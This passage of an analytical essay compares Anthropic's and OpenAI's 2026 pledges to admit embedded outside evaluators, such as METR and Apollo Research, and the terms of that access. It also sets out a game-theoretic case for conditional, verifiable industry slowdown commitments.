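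### Matching promises on outside evaluators

Rivals differ from investors and partners because they don't need a deal. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower development of the most advanced models in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators, without waiting for anyone else. They would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

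On the same day, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do likewise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, presents this as a response to Anthropic, and the timing makes other explanations unlikely. The promise itself is therefore a fairly clear case of one company's commitment prompting another's.

Both companies have since started, though on different terms. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, as described in Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, with the terms Apollo published for its work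 at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Talking to employees | Staff may share almost anything except user data, legal matters and model architecture | Free discussion with pre-approved staff only; OpenAI has to be involved if others make contact |
| Publishing what employees say | No special rule reported | Only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
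| Redactions | Only information in narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

OpenAI's version falls short of what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Real employees can do both. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

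The scope is also narrow. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of one set of internal tests. METR will concentrate on a single large training run. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI, but he was still glad that the company was letting in credible outsiders without being forced to.

In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the company had fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed that. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to evaluators, which would make the evaluators'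 access less valuable.

Anthropic has come closer to keeping its word, but its choice of partners can be criticized too. The first evaluator it named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on it financially. METR fits those criteria much better than Accenture.

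It is less clear that Anthropic's example explains what OpenAI did in November. OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this suggested that political pressure had forced the company to act. California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the programme, but the lawsuit cannot have caused the programme, since OpenAI had said in October that it was finalising contracts. The attack on Hugging Face had also given OpenAI a strong reason to seek outside approval, whatever Anthropic did.

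The sequence shows why such a commitment may bring little lasting advantage. For a few hours, Anthropic was the only large developer that had promised employee-like access. Altman then matched the promise in a public statement, with almost no effort, and took two months to announce a weaker version. A customer who remembers only that both companies admit evaluators will give them equal credit. Anthropic would keep a lead only among the few people with enough time and interest to compare the terms.

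This may still be good for the public. Two companies now give outsiders more access than either did before, and METR can compare what it sees at both. When rivals copy a commitment, it can do a lot of good even if the company that made it first gains almost nothing.

Managers made both pledges, so neither required a board. A founder-controlled company could give METR access on better terms than either pledge offers.

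### Slowing down only together

Anthropic was willing to act alone in admitting evaluators, but in its prospectus it makes slowing down depend on the rest of the industry. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI systems speed up the development of their successors, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails.

Amodei sounded firmer at the opening-bell ceremony for the listing, where he promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34 percent above the offer price. Investors may have expected any delays to be short, or they may not have believed him. Two weeks earlier, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) had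 reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

A lab can have a good reason to make its promise to slow down conditional on its rival doing the same. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two labs each earn 5 if both race ahead and 8 if both slow down, perhaps because they avoid a disaster that would ruin the market for everyone. If only one slows down, it earns 2 and the other earns 10. When a lab promises to slow down whatever happens, its rival can earn 8 by slowing down or 10 by racing, so it will race. If the promise holds only when the rival slows down too, the rival can earn 8 by slowing down or 5 by racing, so it should agree to slow down.

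The conditional promise is thus better for the lab and, in this example, for everyone else. It works only if each lab can quickly see what the other is doing, since a lab that could race in secret would still hope for the payoff of 10. The evaluator pledges are useful here, for reasons that have little to do with customers, because outsiders with good access at both companies could confirm that each had really slowed down without showing either company's methods to the other. OpenAI's restrictions on access matter much more for this purpose than for its reputation.

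Real negotiations would be harder because there are at least five large American developers as well as Chinese ones, and any one that refuses could earn the 10 while the others wait. Competitors who agree to hold back their products also risk breaking antitrust law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

The other labs would also have to believe both Anthropic's threat to keep racing if they race and its promise to slow down if they slow down. The threat is easy to believe because Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on keeping up. The promise is harder to trust because Anthropic dropped its last pledge of that kind when rivals got close. A trust that could enforce the promise against the founders' wishes would help more here than anywhere else, but the founders' influence over the seventh board seat makes it doubtful that the trustees could.
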